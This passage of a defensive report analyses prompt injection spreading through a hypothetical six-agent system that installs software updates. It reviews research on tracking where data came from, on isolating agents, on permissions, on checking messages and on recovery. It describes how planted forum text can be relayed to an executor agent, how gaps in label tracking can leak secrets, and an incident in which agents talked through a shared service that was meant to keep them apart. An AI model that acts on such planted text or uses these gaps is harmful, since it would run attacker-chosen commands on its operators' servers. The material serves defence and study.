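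Only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded against Randori with endorsement turned on, both in the same scenario. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Turning endorsement off blocked the attack, but it also blocked legitimate payment requests in such files. Both kinds of request come from the same untrusted file, so they have the same label.

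Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, instead ask whether the user authorised the action. Before each tool call, PACE traces whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced it. It also works out from the user's authenticated request which actions, targets and values the agent may use. The researchers tested these checks separately on AgentDojo tasks with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
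|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Traced paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| User's authority only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

Blocking every suspicious path made the agent nearly useless. Adding the authority check restored most of its usefulness because the tested version of PACE can allow a call that the path check would block, as long as the user's request covers it. But the authority check alone did almost as well, so tracing contributed little in this test. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, using both checks cut task completion from 66.7% to 36.7%.

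When an attacker adapted to PACE, none of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent, although a sample this small can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 11%. All 30 attacks sought actions outside the user's authority. If the company's standing instruction is only to keep the servers up to date, an update from a false address might fall within that authority, so the company would also have to specify which sources E may use.

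### Where the tracking stops

Another objection, from Garby and colleagues, is that a guarantee covers only what the system tracks. They found several gaps in CaMeL, including one in how it handled conditions. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the flag keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low.

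Another gap was that label tracking did not cover the ordinary Python code that started another attempt when a program failed. Whether an attempt failed could reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest. CaMeL also treated untrusted values as trusted once a program inserted them into a longer text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features of Python make strong guarantees difficult, and recommended a small language designed for security.

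Garby and colleagues built such a language, the LLMbda calculus. Every value carries a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. The language covers both conversations with models and the code that models write. Using the proof-checking system Lean, they proved a property called noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the results not labelled untrusted have the same probabilities, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. Endorsement is a deliberate exception, but a second proof shows that endorsing data can't leak secrets.

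The proof covers every program in the language, but it assumes that all data sources are inside the program and that developers have labelled them correctly. Suppose the reviewer R reads a forum post and saves a comment based on it to a folder that E also reads, and nobody has set up labels for the folder. The LLMbda calculus treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so E could act on the comment without breaking any rule. The company would be safer if its software labelled everything from outside the tracked system as untrusted by default.

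## Isolating agents and limiting what passes between them

Origin labels protect the company only where its software checks them. The company can also keep planted text away from the executor E by removing channels between agents or restricting what those channels carry.

E is isolated from outsiders if nothing they write can reach it through any channel, so blocking messages from the web reader W to E may achieve nothing if the two agents still share a folder. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service even though OpenAI meant to keep them separate, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

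A company's graph should include every service that one agent can write to and another can read, whatever the service is for. Complete isolation would make E useless, because it has to get its tasks from somewhere. The practical aim is to let outside text reach E only after it passes a check.

### Graph cuts

A graph cut is a set of links or agents chosen so that every path from the outside to the target passes through at least one of them. To control a link, the company needs a check that decides what may pass and can't be bypassed. Controlling an agent requires such a check on everything the agent passes on.

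In the system as designed, every path to E ends with the link from the planner P, so controlling that link is enough. Adding one shared folder changes this:

| Channels | A smallest set of links to control | Single agents that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | P to E | The summariser S, or P |
| S and E also share a folder | P to E, and the folder | S |
| W and E share a folder instead | P to E, and the folder | None |

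In the last row, text from the web can bypass S through the folder, and text from an email can bypass W, so the company would have to control at least two agents.

The smallest number of links in a cut equals the largest number of paths to the target that have no link in common. This is a version of a theorem Karl Menger published in 1927. When S and E share a folder, one path runs from the web through W, S and P to E. Another runs from email through the mail reader M, S and the folder to E. These paths share no link, so no single link can be a cut, but both go through S. If some links take more work to check than others, standard algorithms can find the cut that takes the least work.

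A larger cut also gives the attacker more chances. If the checks on two links each miss 5% of planted text and err independently, text sent by both routes has almost a 10% chance of reaching E by at least one of them. Removing the folder might take less work than checking it.

Existing defences often protect only part of a path. Yang and colleagues note that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if the attacker can cause the same harm by another route. They give the example of Maris, which checks messages and tool calls against a policy. Maris depends on all relevant traffic going through its monitors, so it wouldn't protect a folder that someone forgot to monitor. Concentrating defences on the riskiest links has a similar limit, because some of the successful attacks in Li and colleagues' tests went through less critical channels.

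### Relying on a single agent

When S and E share a folder, S seems the natural place to concentrate the defence. Wang's relay tests partly support this, because the Claude models never saved the planted marker. But the tests don't rule out a failure rate of up to 8%, and at that rate there would be a 57% chance that at least one of ten independent pages gets past S (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

S also reads text from every outside source. If the control is S's own judgement, it is exposed to every attack it has to stop. An ordinary program that checks S's output against fixed rules doesn't have this weakness, because no wording can change the rules. The program will still accept a false claim in the right format.

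A second control later in the path reduces dependence on S. If S lets through 10% of planted text and a check on the link from P to E misses 10% of that, 1% reaches E. But if both miss the same texts, up to 10% could reach E.

Yang and colleagues observe that central controllers can improve visibility but also increase the damage if the controller fails or an attacker takes it over. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes distributing the checks by giving each agent a sidecar, a separate program that handles all the agent's messages and outside calls. The sidecar can allow a message, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user to approve it.

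With sidecars, a fault in one would expose only one agent's traffic instead of the whole system's. But the company would have to maintain six of them, and a mistake in a policy they all share would affect every agent. Some of the proposed policies depend on a message's meaning, so they would produce the same kinds of error as other detectors.

### Permissions limited by role

Role permissions restrict each agent to the tools it needs for its job. W can read pages but not run commands, and E can install updates but not delete logs. The software that carries out tool calls has to enforce these restrictions, since a planted instruction might lead an agent to ignore a rule in its prompt.

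*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, gives an example close to the company's system. An organisation lets an update agent write almost anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no right to order this. If the agent had permission only to install updates, it could not delete the logs.

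The same limits can apply to skills, which are add-on packages. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) proposes a manifest that lists the files and tools each skill may use. A gateway checks the manifest before every operation. A sandbox keeps the skill's file access, network calls and memory writes within a scope declared in advance.

Checking every operation at the gateway matters. The six agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

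Role permissions prevent W, S or another agent from misusing a tool it doesn't need, but they don't stop W's text from influencing a command that E is permitted to run. They cause little inconvenience while the agents' jobs stay the same, but an unusual task may have to wait until someone changes the permissions.

### Permitted sequences of agent calls

A system can also restrict which agents may act after one another. ControlValve, a defence from 2025, enforces permitted sequences of agent calls.

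Suppose the company allows two kinds of task. A research task can use W, M, S and the reviewer R, while an update task can continue to P and E. The orchestrator then can't call E during a research task, even if a fake error report like those in Triedman and colleagues' tests leads it to try. The restriction would also limit how many other agents the orchestrator could turn to after one refused a harmful step.

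The forum post would still get through in an update task, because the normal path for such a task, from W through S and P to E, is a permitted sequence. Restricting sequences also removes some of the flexibility that makes an orchestrator useful. If an update fails for an unexpected reason, P might need to send W back to the web for an explanation. The company would have to allow that sequence in advance or let the task fail.

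### Messages with fixed fields

A brief with fixed fields has no room for a sentence from the forum, and an ordinary program can check it.

Suppose S's brief consists of a product from a list of 40, one of that product's five latest versions and one of three urgency levels. There are 600 possible briefs (40 × 5 × 3). An attacker who completely controlled S's output could choose among them but couldn't add a command or a download address. E would get the address from a list the company maintains. The numeric channel that defeated one of the attacks on TradingAgents was similarly narrow.

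The attacker could still choose a false version or urgency level. A program could reject any version older than the installed one, but it couldn't check whether the urgency level was right. The company could have R look up the urgency level in the software maker's own notices.

The set of fields must also stay fixed, so the checking program should reject any message with a field it doesn't recognise. One attack in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* adds fields to a tool's output and puts instructions in them. It succeeded in 38% of attempts against a system protected only by its prompts.

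Fixed fields need to apply to every route in a cut. If S sends P a narrow brief but also saves W's complete notes to a folder that E reads, the restriction protects only one of the two routes.

The main drawback is that useful information gets lost too. If the software maker warns customers to back up their database before installing a new version, the warning doesn't get through because the brief has no field for it. The company could add a yes-or-no field for backups, but the next release may need a different field. Fixed fields suit routine updates much better than research or debugging, where nobody knows in advance what information the agents will need to pass on.

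### Separate memories

If each agent can read only its own memory, planted text that W saves can't reappear in E's context a week later. Separate memories also remove links that are easy to overlook, because a shared store connects every agent that writes to it with every agent that reads it. In the company's system, one store shared by all six agents would put E one transfer away from W and M.

Separation doesn't affect the text that agents send each other. S can still copy the recommendation from W's notes into the brief, and P can save it in memory as a finding from S. An agent can also contaminate its own later tasks through its memory. The company could prevent some of this by erasing W's memory after each task, since W has little need to remember old forum posts.

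The company can restrict reading and writing differently. For example, E could write reports that R reads, without being able to read anything R saves. R could then check E's work without giving outside text another route to E. The six agencies recommend a related restriction, in which agents work in enclaves that can't write to logs, so a compromised agent can't alter the record of what it did.

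The agents become less useful when they share less. If E discovers that an update caused a crash, P needs to know before it plans the next update. E would have to report this to P in a message, which a program can check, instead of writing it to a shared memory that anyone can add to. But someone has to decide in advance which discoveries are worth sending.

### Approved lists of outside hosts

The company could let E connect only to a list of servers run by the software makers the company uses. A download from a false address would then fail, even if W, S and P had all passed the address on. The list would also make it harder for an attacker to get stolen data out of the system, because E couldn't send it to an unknown server.

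Such a list would also block the online service that the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used, but the version of the attack that didn't use the service still travelled several hops.

A list of approved hosts doesn't control what is on them. If a software maker publishes its releases on a public code-sharing site, approving the site may also approve files from everyone else who uses it, so the list would have to name the maker's own pages. The list also has to cover every tool that can open a connection, which the one in JPMorgan's server does not.

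OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more flexible control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to continue. This permits legitimate transfers to new hosts, but it depends on correct detection and on the user's judgement.

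A short list hinders E very little because E downloads from the same few makers every month. It would hinder W much more. If W could read only the makers' pages, the forum post would never enter the system, but W would also miss early reports of a faulty update.

### Human approval and limits on damage

A person can check E's commands before they run. If E runs 60 commands a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing all of them would take two hours, while reviewing only the five that install new software would take ten minutes. The six agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could be misled into skipping approval.

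Requiring approval adds a check between P and E, but the reviewer may have no better information than E. A reviewer who sees only that P recommends version 5.2 has no reason to suspect that the recommendation came from a forum post. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes this problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In its launch post, OWASP reports that polished explanations from agents have misled people into approving harmful actions. A useful approval screen would show the exact address, the origin label and any difference from the previous update.

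Fixed limits can reduce the damage when both the agents and the reviewer make a mistake. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will try to mislead the worker, so the software limits how much the worker can refund. A similar limit could let E update two servers and make it wait a day before updating the rest. A malicious update would still damage the first two, and every legitimate security fix would reach the remaining servers a day later.

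### A test of four measures together

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, by Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy, tested several of these measures on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The researchers made 50 attempts at each of 14 types of attack. They tried every type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate among the three models. At first, the agents' only protection was instructions in their prompts.

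The first three measures were signed messages with a record of contributors, checks on everything that entered or left an agent, and tool permissions limited by role. The fourth was a detector of unusual traffic. The average in the last column weights each category by its number of attack types:

| Protection | User input (3 types) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) | Average |
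|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Role permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Traffic detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The paper reports that the combined measures reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Its category rates imply a final figure of about 3.2%, and it doesn't explain the difference. The reduction is large either way, and no single measure came close to it.

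Role permissions blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on their own they did not reduce attacks through messages between agents, which stayed at 31%. The boundary checks on message format, length and apparent instructions greatly reduced attacks through tool output, but they also had no effect on attacks between agents.

The result for signed messages is harder to believe. According to the paper, an attacker can't use injected instructions to forge a valid signature. But an attacker whose text is relayed through S doesn't need to forge one, because S signs the brief that carries the text. The record of contributors might have helped produce the result, or the malicious messages in the test might have lacked valid signatures.

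The average success rate of 2.8% after signing is also puzzling. According to the paper, signing stopped three of the four types of attack between agents. The fourth, which floods the recipient with text, succeeded 28% of the time before signing. If signing didn't affect it, the average for the category would be at least 7% (28% ÷ 4). A company should not expect signatures alone to stop relayed content nearly this well.

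The measures added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than this delay. The classifier in the boundary checks flagged 2.3% of harmless material, so if it checked each of the 15 messages in a workflow once and its errors were independent, about 29% of clean workflows would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

All these figures come from one system, three models from 2024 and a fixed set of attack texts. Paul and Nandy expect adaptive attackers to do better. Their test measured whether an agent exceeded its permitted scope, so it could miss an attack like the false download address, where every agent stays within its role.

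### Recovery after planted text has spread

Blocking the path to E prevents further harm, but Yang and colleagues point out that copies of the planted text can remain in memories and files, and that an attack may also leave behind credentials, delegated permissions and new agents. A complete recovery means dealing with all of these and then verifying that the system is safe again.

Suppose the company discovers the malicious forum post a week after W read it. The recommendation is now in W's notes, S's old briefs, R's comments and P's plans. If the company resets only S, the new S will read W's notes for its next brief and pick up the recommendation again. Resetting all six agents won't help if the notes are in a folder outside their memories, because the contaminated notes can infect the new agents too.

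The order of the clean-up therefore matters:

1. Stop the agents and block the forum post, so that nothing makes new copies.
2. Find every memory entry and file that came from the post.
3. Remove or restore these copies, revoke any permissions the attack obtained and shut down subagents that inherited the content.
4. Check the stored data again, then restart the agents together.

Finding the copies is the hardest step because a text search may miss paraphrases. With origin labels, the company can list everything an agent wrote after reading contaminated material, although the list will include many harmless files.

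The search also has to be nearly perfect. If the company has a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, its chance of finding them all is 59% if there are five copies (0.9⁵) and 12% if there are 20 (0.9²⁰). A single missed copy may restart the spread if an agent reads it regularly.

Restoring every memory and folder from a backup avoids most of this searching. The backup must date from before W first read the post, so the company needs reliable logs of what W read. Restoring it also discards a week of legitimate notes and decisions. The backup can't undo what happened outside the agents, such as a program that E installed or an email that M's software sent to a customer, so the company has to repair those separately.

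Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment, so there is little evidence about how often a clean-up like this succeeds or how long a company should watch for the text to return.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official and industry documents are recommendations, so a company can ignore them without breaking a rule. Much of their advice on communication between agents is about who sent a message.

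OWASP's Top 10 has separate entries for poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The communication entry, ASI07, has nine guidelines, and Velida quotes several of them in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*. Agents should have their own credentials, authenticate each other, and encrypt and sign their messages. They should also reject replayed messages and refuse to use weak or outdated protocols.

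These measures do little against a forum post that S copies into a genuine brief. ASI07's more relevant recommendation is to check messages for hidden or altered instructions and for changes in their purpose, but this again requires a detector. Velida's example checks a message's structure and size but doesn't look for instructions inside its fields.

The US standards agency NIST doesn't yet have controls specific to multi-agent systems, but it plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to five uses of AI that include them. As of 20 October 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for multi-agent systems.

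According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests from organisations that responded to a NIST request for information included controls written specifically for agents, fixed rules enforced by software, minimal permissions, and monitoring that lets operators undo changes.

The six national agencies give the fullest recommendations for securing the path a message takes as well as its sender. They recommend authenticating calls between agents, separating agents by function, strictly controlling handoffs and defining which steps an agent may take. They also say that agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions, that delegated authority should expire and that high-risk agents should run in separate domains. Operators should keep a common log of all exchanges between agents and be able to return the system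 to an earlier state.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This needs care, because in the company's system R and P could both approve an update after reading the same brief, and the forum post would then influence both approvals.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems. Using an agent to run commands on a company's live servers would probably go against that advice.
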